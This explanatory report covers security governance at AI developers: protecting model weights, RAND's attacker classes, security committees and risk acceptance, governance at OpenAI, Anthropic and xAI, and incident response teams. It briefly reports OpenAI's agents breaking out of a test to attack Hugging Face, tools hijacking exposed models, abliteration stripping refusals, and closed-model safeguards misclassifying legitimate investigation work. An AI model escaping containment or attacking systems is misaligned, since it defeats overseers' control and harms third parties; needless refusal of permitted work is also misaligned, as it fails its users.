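# Information Security Governance for AI Systems: Committees, Incident Response Teams and the Protection of Model Weights

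## Assets, attackers and security roles

Information security protects information, and the computers that hold it, from people who would steal, alter or disable them. Information security governance establishes who sets the rules, who may grant exceptions and who takes charge when somebody breaks in. Banks, hospitals and armies have done this for decades. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models do it too, and they face many of the same problems, such as leaked passwords and outdated software. But they also own model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the model's architecture (the fixed structure the numbers fit into) and enough computing power can run the model.

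The National Research Council's *At the Nexus of Cybersecurity and Public Policy* (2014) lists the harms that attackers can do through computers: crime, lost privacy, stolen trade secrets, espionage, disrupted services, physical damage and threats to national security. Security staff usually classify attacks by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information, so a thief who copies a company's model weights compromises it. Integrity means that data and systems are changed only with their owners' authorisation. Data poisoning compromises integrity by slipping doctored documents into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Availability means that permitted users can reach a system when they need it. An attacker who knocks a model's servers offline compromises availability, even without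 stealing or altering anything.

The three can conflict. A developer could make its weights almost impossible to steal by locking the only disk that holds them in a vault, but it could not then use them in a product.

### What a developer has to protect

Model weights are the most important asset to protect for a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. But an attacker can do a lot of damage without the finished weights. During a long training run, engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. A late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and it may lack the safety training that developers add towards the end.

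Training data is harder to keep exclusive because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as the research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). For much of this data, tampering is a greater concern than disclosure. The code that trains the model and the code that serves it to customers are also assets. This code reveals the model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building.

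Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better, are another asset. To illustrate their value, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the report on weights, notes that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Insights are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most important are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

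Credentials (passwords, login tokens and the keys that let a program use a paid model) are worth stealing for their own sake. Google researchers found underground sellers offering access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's summary of Financial Times reporting. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account.

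The last asset is the computing cluster, the thousands of specialised chips on which models train and run. Some intruders want only the machine time. The security company Symantec set up a decoy AI server and caught an attack tool that looks for unprotected models and uses them, at the owner's expense, to plan further break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human input. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests. Other intruders might want to sabotage a training run or attack the chips' built-in software. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* treats both as serious threats and examines where the assumptions behind general-purpose security standards fail in AI data centres.

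### Why weights are a special case

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND's 2024 report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process (a thousand make about 750 words). These figures are old for the field, but they show how large the difference is. The developer's spending on chips, data and research produces one set of files, the model's weights. A rival would have to pay for all of that again to reproduce the model, but a thief with the files needs only the architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

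A company can isolate the files only so far, because it also has to use them. It can keep a backup encrypted and offline, but to answer customers it must load the weights, in a form the chips can calculate with, onto machines that take requests over the internet at all hours. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for this work, with strictly partitioned systems and data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction.

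Stealing model weights means copying them, so the original stays in place and the model answers customers as before. If nobody was watching the network, the developer may never find out. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make copying easier to spot or block.

A developer cannot recall stolen model weights the way a bank can replace a stolen card or an administrator can reset a leaked password. If an intruder is using a model that still runs on the developer's machines, the developer can cut off access. The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported case of this kind from April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. Stolen weights, however, run on the thief's own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor them, restrict them or switch them off.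 By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

It is debatable whether weights are also a developer's most valuable asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some insights are, in certain respects, worth more than any single model, because a better training method improves every model its owner builds afterwards. But a thief needs chips, data and good engineers to exploit a stolen method, so the answer probably depends on the thief. A criminal gang gets more from the weights, while a state with its own computing clusters might prefer the method. RAND started with weights partly for a practical reason. Most people who work with weights never need to read out the whole file, so a company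 can put them behind an interface that resists copying, which it can't do with an idea that two hundred employees use every day.

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a recent example of these "open-weight" models, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes the policy fight it set off in Washington. Published weights are no longer secret, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. The remaining concern is integrity, meaning whether the file a hospital downloads is the one the developer released, and whether anyone tampered with the training data beforehand or altered the weights in transit.

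Altering open-weight models is common. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a modification that stops a model refusing requests. It reports that a search for the term on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, returned more than 8,000 models. Someone who modifies their own copy has not broken into anything. The integrity problem affects anyone who later obtains the altered version without knowing it was changed, though the missing safeguards can harm other people too.

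Some companies also defend open weights on security grounds. In July 2026 more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that open weights let more people find and fix flaws. Hugging Face benefited from open weights when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. It used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed models misclassified the work as an attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

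### Five classes of attacker

How much protection is enough depends on the expected attackers. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and head start behind them. The classes apply to individual operations, so an intelligence agency counts as a minor attacker when it tries a list of leaked passwords on a thousand companies.

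| Class | Comparable to | Budget | Head start | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; better hackers firing at random |
| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to sensitive systems | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
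| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Real cases match these categories only loosely because attackers' budgets are not public. A hobbyist who tries default passwords on exposed servers is OC1. The tool that Symantec caught, which searches for any open model it can find, looks like OC2. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, an insider case that belongs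 in OC3. Sandworm, the Russian group that a Google analyst tied to an attack on Ukraine's power grid, is probably OC4. The breach of Iran's nuclear programme, which RAND cites as proof that heavy investment in security can still fail, may have required capabilities closer to OC5.

RAND defines each class to include the abilities of the ones below it. A state team with a thousand specialists can also guess a password, and it has good reason to try that first, because guessing takes little effort and doesn't reveal its better tools. A company preparing for state attackers therefore still needs basic defenses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate ways of stealing insights, and the experts judged several of them, such as exposed credentials and badly configured systems, feasible for every class down to OC1.

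Insiders are hard to place on this scale. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to the office and its computer systems. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment, but acknowledged that the measures overlap only in part.

A second complication is that RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, while the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4-type operations a year. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 5%, twenty attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one success.

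AI is also making the lower classes of attacker more capable. In an earlier RAND study, people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours almost never solved the harder of a set of hacking exercises. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same exercises to Anthropic's coding agent, with prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A plan that assumes OC1 attackers cannot write their own attack code is therefore out of date, although the exercises had no active defender and defenders also have AI.

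RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker class of the same number. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun turning the top level into a standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The industry is still some way from SL5. In *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Daily Sabah relays a Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a claim Reuters could not verify.

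### Who does what

The board of directors answers for the whole company and decides how much risk it will accept. A security committee, a standing group with a written mandate, sets policy, settles disputes and accepts or refuses particular risks. The chief information security officer (CISO) runs the security programme. Monitoring staff watch the logs and alerts. The incident response team, often called a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), analyses and contains an attack and coordinates everyone else's response. Each system owner is a manager answerable for one system, such as a training cluster, and knows what normal use of it looks like. In a small firm, one person may hold three of these jobs.

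The division of roles matters because the people who see a security problem sometimes lack the authority to fix it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI employees complained about lax security to senior leaders and the board for years, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. The company says it invests heavily in security. According to one of the newspaper's sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, a decision that an analyst monitoring alerts could not have made.

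Suppose that at two in the morning an alert shows a checkpoint moving from its usual storage to a server that has never received one. The analyst on duty checks which account started the transfer and calls the system owner, who knows of no planned job. The analyst then hands the case to the response team, which cuts the connection, suspends the account and preserves the logs. The CISO has to decide whether to halt the training run while the team works, and whether to wake the chief executive and warn the board.

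By breakfast the team has learned that a researcher with a deadline copied the checkpoint to a test machine because the approved one was full. Nothing left the company, but the test machine has weaker protection than the rules require, and the researcher's manager wants to keep using it for six weeks. Neither the response team nor the system owner has the authority to allow that, so the request goes to the security committee. The committee can refuse it or record a risk acceptance, which is a written decision to tolerate a known weakness, usually until a set date.

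## Security committees and the authority to accept risk

The committee that receives the manager's request can grant it only because someone above has delegated the authority to do so. In most large companies that authority starts with the board, which often leaves the details to a small committee of directors who follow risk more closely. The directors delegate some of the authority to an executive security committee of senior managers. The CISO brings cases to that committee with a recommendation on each. System owners may accept small risks on their own systems without asking anyone.

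Companies can organise this differently and still follow the two documents that security managers use most. One is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard that auditors use to certify security programmes. Its leadership clauses require top management to set the security policy, assign roles and authority, and pay for the work. Top management must also review the whole programme at planned intervals, including audit results, known risks and the outcome of decisions from the last review. Every risk needs an owner, who approves the plan for dealing with it and accepts any remaining risk. But the company chooses its own threshold for acceptable risk, so a certificate is better evidence that someone accepted a risk than that the decision was sound.

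The other document is the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Version 2.0 (2024) added a part called Govern, which lists results to aim for: leaders answer for cyber risk and have written down how much of it they will tolerate, people with security duties have the authority and money to carry them out, and someone checks whether the strategy is working. Govern also covers suppliers, which matters to a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company. The item closest to a committee's weekly business is in another part, Identify, where NIST asks organisations to assess, record and track exceptions.

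### What a charter contains

The board creates a security committee by approving a charter, which opens with the committee's mandate. The wording of the mandate matters at an AI developer because a committee with authority over "corporate IT" may have none over the research clusters, which hold the model checkpoints.

Security and engineering are the obvious members. Research belongs on the committee because its staff create the weights, ask for many of the exceptions, and will work around rules they did not help write. Lawyers know which contracts and laws a decision might breach. The privacy officer represents customers whose conversations are logged, and sometimes employees the security team wants to monitor. Human resources is included because many security decisions become decisions about people, such as who loses access on the day they resign.

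The quorum rule sets the attendance required for a decision to count. If it specifies only a number of members, the committee can approve a risky exception when its security staff are absent. A careful charter names the roles that must be present.

The longest part of a security committee's charter usually covers decision rights: which risks each level may accept, for how long, and which risks nobody may accept. The charter should also say how the committee decides. If it votes, five departments with a deadline can outvote the one that understands the attack. The chair can instead decide after hearing everybody, but then the choice of chair matters a lot, because a CISO would be approving her own recommendations and a technology chief would be ruling on delays to his own products.

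Most requests can wait for a monthly meeting. For urgent ones, the charter lets two or three named members decide overnight, and the full committee confirms or reverses the decision at its next meeting. Disputes go to the chief executive and then to the board committee, which typically meets every quarter. Each step needs a time limit, because delay benefits whichever side already has what it wants.

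The charter also lists the measures that the committee and the board receive. Useful measures include how many people can read the weights, how many exceptions have passed their end date, and how long the company takes to remove access from someone who has left. These are more useful than counts of blocked attacks, which mostly reflect how much indiscriminate attack traffic arrived that month. The number of refused requests is also worth reporting, because a committee that never refuses a request may be a formality.

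### One request, from form to record

The researcher's manager wants to keep the checkpoint on the test machine, outside the restricted store, for six weeks. Her first version of the form reads "needed for deadline, low risk", which gives the committee no basis for a decision. The security staff help her rewrite it as a risk statement, which describes what could happen, what weakness would allow it, and what the company would lose. Forty people have accounts on the test network, and its machines can open connections to the internet. Anyone who took over one of those accounts could copy the checkpoint out, and the company could not get it back.

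Nobody has good data on how often thieves take checkpoints from test machines, and a likelihood score of "2 out of 5" would only hide how little is known. The committee can still compare the test machine with the approved store, which six people can reach and which has no route to the internet.

The committee has several options. It could order the team to delete the copy, which would mean missing the deadline. It could make room in the approved store by delaying someone else's job. The head of research probably knows which job could wait, though she may not say so unless asked. The team could run its test on an older checkpoint that would be less useful to a thief. Or the committee could let the copy stay temporarily and add compensating controls, which are extra protections that make up for the missing ones.

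Under this company's charter, a system owner may accept a low risk on her system for up to 30 days, and the CISO may accept a moderate one for up to 90. Only the committee may let model weights leave the restricted store, whatever the risk score, because their loss would be permanent and would affect the whole company. For the company's most capable model, the board committee must also agree. The head of research may argue for the request but has no vote on it, because her team benefits.

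This checkpoint comes from a smaller model, so the committee can decide alone. It asks the infrastructure team when the approved store will have room. The team says 19 days, so the committee shortens the six weeks to three.

| Entry | What the committee writes down |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone who takes over an account on the test network could copy the checkpoint and send it out; the company could not recover it |
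| Decision | Accept for 21 days; the manager asked for 42 |
| Reason | The approved store has no room for 19 days, and an older checkpoint would not answer the research question |
| Compensating controls | No outside connections; access for three named people; encrypted disk; an alert each time anyone reads the file |
| Risk owner | Head of research |
| Expiry | Access ends automatically on day 21, and security staff confirm that the copy is gone |
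| Dissent | The CISO objects: the machine has old software that the controls do not fix |

The CISO's objection freezes the approval for two working days, while the file stays encrypted and nobody may use it. The chief executive hears both sides and decides. If he sides with the researchers, the CISO may go to the chair of the board committee without his permission, and her dissent stays in the record whatever the result. A CISO who did this every month would soon lose her job, so the right is useful mainly because everyone involved knows she has it.

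Expiry dates help limit the number of exceptions open at any time, which is roughly the number granted each month multiplied by their average length in months. A committee that grants ten a month, for six weeks each, has about 14 open at once. If renewals extend the average to a year, it has 120, and each one may give an attacker another place to steal from. Some charters therefore send a second renewal up to the next level, where somebody has to explain why a temporary exception has lasted so long.

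### Where the CISO reports

A CISO who reports to the technology chief is close to the engineers and can often get a flaw fixed the same day. But the technology chief is also responsible for release dates, and may settle a conflict between security and the schedule before the committee hears of it. Reporting to the chief executive frees the CISO from the engineering budget, though the CISO must then compete with many other concerns for the chief executive's attention. Reporting directly to the board gives the most formal independence, but directors meet only a few times a year and can't resolve disputes over matters such as storage.

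Many companies combine these arrangements. An executive manages the CISO day to day, but the CISO also reports directly to the board, sometimes with no other managers in the room. New York's financial regulator requires CISOs at the firms it supervises to report to the board in writing at least once a year.

OpenAI employees told the New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its CISO, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. They described the chief executive, Sam Altman, as not closely involved, according to the newspaper's report, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Brockman was also taking over the ChatGPT business, according to a July CNBC report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

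That month OpenAI also moved its safety teams under a vice president of research, a separate change meant to bring safety and research closer together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. People make the same argument for putting a CISO under the technology chief. It has some merit, because a security team that hears about a new cluster only after engineers have built it can do little to change it. The drawback is that disagreements stay inside one executive's department unless the security team can also raise them with someone outside it.

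### Whether board committees reduce breaches

The best-known study of board committees and breaches found that companies with a technology committee on their board were more likely than other companies to report a breach in a given year. The study, *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young, 2016), covered breaches reported between 2005 and 2014.

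Most of the effect came from young committees and from breaches by outsiders. As a committee became more established, its company grew less likely to report a breach. Higgs and colleagues also found that share prices fell less after an external breach if the company had a technology committee. The smaller fall reflects what investors believed, and they may have been mistaken.

One explanation for the main result is that boards set up technology committees when they already feel exposed, so the danger came before the committee. Another is that the committee leads the company to detect and report more of its breaches. A hypothetical example shows how strong this reporting bias can be. Suppose that 10% of companies without a committee suffer a breach each year, and that they detect and report 30% of those breaches. Among companies with a committee, only 8% suffer a breach, but they detect and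 report half. The researcher would see breach rates of 3% and 4%, so companies with committees would appear to suffer a third more breaches when they actually suffered a fifth fewer.

Using data from 2003 to 2008, Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013) found that companies were less likely to have a breach when the executive in charge of information technology belonged to the top management team. That result supports giving technical people seniority, but it too relies on breaches that came to light.

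Both studies are also hard to apply to model weights. Much of what companies reported in those years was lost personal data, because US state laws require them to tell the people affected. When someone steals a checkpoint, there are no affected customers to notify. The research therefore gives little reason to think that creating a committee will by itself protect a developer's weights, and no good reason to think that it will make them less secure.

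### The committee at OpenAI

When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May of that year, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members. By September he had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reports that the committee could now, alongside the full board, delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety. The committee also recommended more staff for round-the-clock security operations, which OpenAI said it would provide.

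The committee's present powers date from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue its stated mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan beforehand. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The committee stays with the nonprofit and oversees safety and security practices for developing and deploying models across OpenAI. It can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

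On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general count every action and decision of the committee's members as a safety and security issue. A director therefore may not oppose a committee demand on the grounds that it would hurt the share price, even if meeting it would be ruinously expensive.

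Fortune (2025) described a panel of four in November 2025, and Kolter said its concerns ranged from catastrophic misuse to the everyday safety of widely used chatbots. Besides Kolter, the members named in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now advises the US government on AI standards. In his government job, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

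Independence is harder to arrange than authority. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director at the time of the reorganisation except Kolter would also sit on the company's board. Kolter attends that board as a non-voting observer, and the conditions required a second director with no seat there within a year. Christiano fits that description. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes him as saying the day after he joined that he did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

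The committee's power to halt a release comes late for protecting weights, because a thief can copy them well before customers see the model. The committee could use its wider power to require protective measures before then, if its members hear about a weakness in time. They are part-time directors, and most of what they know about the training clusters comes from the people who run them.

### Anthropic and xAI

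At Anthropic, outside control works mainly through the choice of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic says the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, citing the company's S-1, the registration document for its sale of shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust does not manage daily operations. The trust could therefore replace directors who tolerated poor security, but it could not reject a request to move a checkpoint.

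The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it does not fully control. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust fills three of the seven seats directly and other shareholders fill three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through their own company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes, so four people can direct the whole block. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body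 rather than a safety body.

Security falls more naturally to the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its two members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic confirmed in 2025 that it had set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous model capabilities, created a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy's 2025 versions, this officer approved decisions to train or release models and had to tell the board promptly about serious breaches of the policy.

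Anthropic hired its CISO, Vitaly Gudanets, from Netflix. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), the technology chief reports to Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board. If she overruled a security objection to something the engineers wanted, an appeal to the board's chair would go back to her. The obvious alternative is to appeal to the two outside directors on the safety and risk committee.

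Appealing over the chief executive's head is harder at xAI. The company belongs to SpaceX, whose 2026 share sale concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic spreads power among seven founders. An appeal against Musk's decision is unlikely to achieve much if he also has the final say over who hears it. The Hindustan Times article *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* compares the two companies' prospectuses and finds that Anthropic gave about 80 of 261 pages to risks and SpaceX about 38 of 277. Page counts are weak evidence, especially for SpaceX, because its prospectus also has to cover a rocket business.

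### The warnings at OpenAI

The warnings that OpenAI staff gave their leaders and directors, which Reuters described in November 2026, began before the company had a Safety and Security Committee. Five people told Reuters that some employees were already objecting before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone who could open it could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work, according to The Indian Express. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. Researchers also modified internal tools, including the isolated environments in which they test new models, and the company did not always check the changes for security problems.

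An outsider then got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's models. The forum was separate from other internal systems, and the intruder obtained no login details for them, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of the 2024 New York Times report that revealed the intrusion. Reuters says that the hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. This limits the damage, but it also somewhat supports the employees' complaint, since details of the company's best model were apparently in channels that everyone there could read.

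OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the intruder had not touched customers' or partners' data. They did not inform the FBI either. According to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), a Hungarian account, they believed the hacker had no links to a foreign government and so saw no threat to national security. They may have been right, but investigators with access to intelligence could have tested that belief in ways a company cannot. In data like those of Higgs and colleagues, OpenAI would have appeared unbreached for more than a year.

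Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with the executives. He had argued in an internal memo, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the intrusion, he shared the memo with some board members. The reports do not record the board ordering any change in response. He later lost his job and says his warnings were the reason, which OpenAI denies.

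By 2026 the committee had its new powers, but something similar happened. Two employees emailed executives to say that nobody was monitoring OpenAI's newest models properly during testing. According to DT Next, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and they added no further protections. Months later OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The people responsible for the schedule apparently decided the question themselves, whereas the head of research in the worked example could argue for her team's request but had no vote. The newspaper's account does not mention whether anyone recorded the decision as an accepted risk, with an owner and an end date, or took it to Kolter's committee.

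Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and several have left the company, so their accounts may be one-sided. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made the charge under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is this tense. OpenAI does not deny that employees raised concerns. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. OpenAI also says that the shared repository does not contain model weights, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Another spokesperson had conceded to the New York Times that OpenAI needed "to move faster" on security.

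A committee can act on warnings only if staff are willing to give them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then warned in an open letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's position that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can an employee worried about a test cluster, who may therefore keep quiet.

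OpenAI has since put more people and money into the problem. Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August, now leads work to secure internal systems. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced its "next internal security sprint". Researchers from the start-up Cathedral Systems will use OpenAI's models to attack its defences alongside its own teams, according to an OpenAI post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI will also pay up to $172,000 to people who report exceptional flaws.

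In late October, Cathedral said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details about models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

When the sprint ends, however, the engineers will be free for other work. Sottiaux also oversees product development, so he will presumably have a say in how many of them return to it.

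## How an incident response team is organised

A security committee can take weeks over a decision, but somebody has to respond to an intrusion the same night. The first standing team for this work dates from 1988. That November, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. The Morris worm disabled thousands of computers, a tenth of those online by a common but rough estimate. Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they struggled to tell everyone else, partly because many sites had disconnected to protect themselves and could no longer receive email.

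Within weeks DARPA, the US defence research agency, was funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centre was called the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. The university owns the CERT trademark and encourages others to use CSIRT instead, so the field has two abbreviations for much the same thing. FIRST, the global association of such teams, had more than 820 members in over 110 countries by December 2025.

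### Models and authority

The Software Engineering Institute's *Resources for Creating a CSIRT* includes a 2003 handbook that describes five models for organising the work, each with strengths and weaknesses.

| Model | Who responds | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc security team | System administrators, alongside their usual jobs | A small firm with few incidents | Nobody sees patterns across incidents |
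| Distributed | Named staff in each division, under one manager | A company whose divisions run very different systems | Members' usual managers compete for their time |
| Central | A dedicated team | A company that runs most of its systems from one place | The team may know little about a remote site |
| Combined | A small dedicated team, plus named staff in the divisions | A large company with many sites | Two groups must keep each other informed |
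| Coordinating | A team that helps separate organisations work together | A country, an industry or a research network | It usually cannot give orders |

A frontier developer would probably want the combined model, because a central team knows how intruders behave and the engineers who run a training cluster know which jobs they can stop safely.

A team also needs to know what it may do without asking. The *Handbook for Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (West-Brown, Stikvoort and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three levels of authority. A team with full authority can disconnect a machine on its own, which suits a company that could lose valuable files within minutes. A team with shared authority takes part in the decision but cannot dictate it, which suits a hospital or a factory, where switching off the wrong machine could hurt someone. A team with no authority can only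 advise, which is the normal position of a national team dealing with private companies.

One team can have different grades of authority over different systems. In the earlier example of the misplaced checkpoint, the response team could suspend an account by itself, but only the CISO could halt the training run. A company should write down these limits before an incident, because an analyst who is unsure of her authority at 2 a.m. will probably wait for someone else to decide.

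Two other groups do related work. The security operations centre (SOC) does the monitoring and passes anything that looks serious to the response team. In many companies the SOC has absorbed the response team, and the same people do both jobs. The product security team handles flaws in what the company sells. If a researcher finds a security bug in the company's phone app, this team gets it fixed and warns customers, even if nobody has attacked the company.

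FIRST's *CSIRT Services Framework* lists everything a response team might offer, under five headings:

- Information security event management: monitoring systems and sorting the alerts.
- Information security incident management: analysing, containing and coordinating the response to attacks.
- Vulnerability management: finding weaknesses, or receiving reports of them, and getting them fixed.
- Situational awareness: keeping track of threats and of the state of the company's own systems.
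- Knowledge transfer: training, exercises and advice.

FIRST does not expect any team to do all of this. A new team might handle only incidents and leave monitoring to a contractor.

### A stolen login, from alert to review

In April 2025 NIST replaced its 2012 incident response guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The older guide described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Lessons from one incident fed into preparation for the next. The new guide explains that this cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare, narrow and usually over within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

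The new guide, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, organises the work around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which involves the whole company, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Improvement continues throughout, so staff can pass on a lesson as soon as they learn it. The revision omits most of the older guide's technical instructions because these change too quickly for a fixed document. It is therefore more useful to managers than to an analyst in the middle of an attack, who needs the company's own playbooks (step-by-step instructions for common incidents). NIST lets organisations keep whichever model suits them, and the four phases are still an easy way to remember the order of events.

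Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday a project manager types her password and one-time code into a fake copy of her company's login page. A thief uses them immediately. That evening, monitoring software flags a login from a city where she has never worked. The analyst on duty assumes that she is travelling and closes the alert without calling her.

Under NIST's definitions, the login is an adverse event, which is any event with negative consequences, whatever the cause. An adverse event is an incident only if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or if it breaks the law or security policy. The company has had an incident since Monday morning, but nobody has recognised it.

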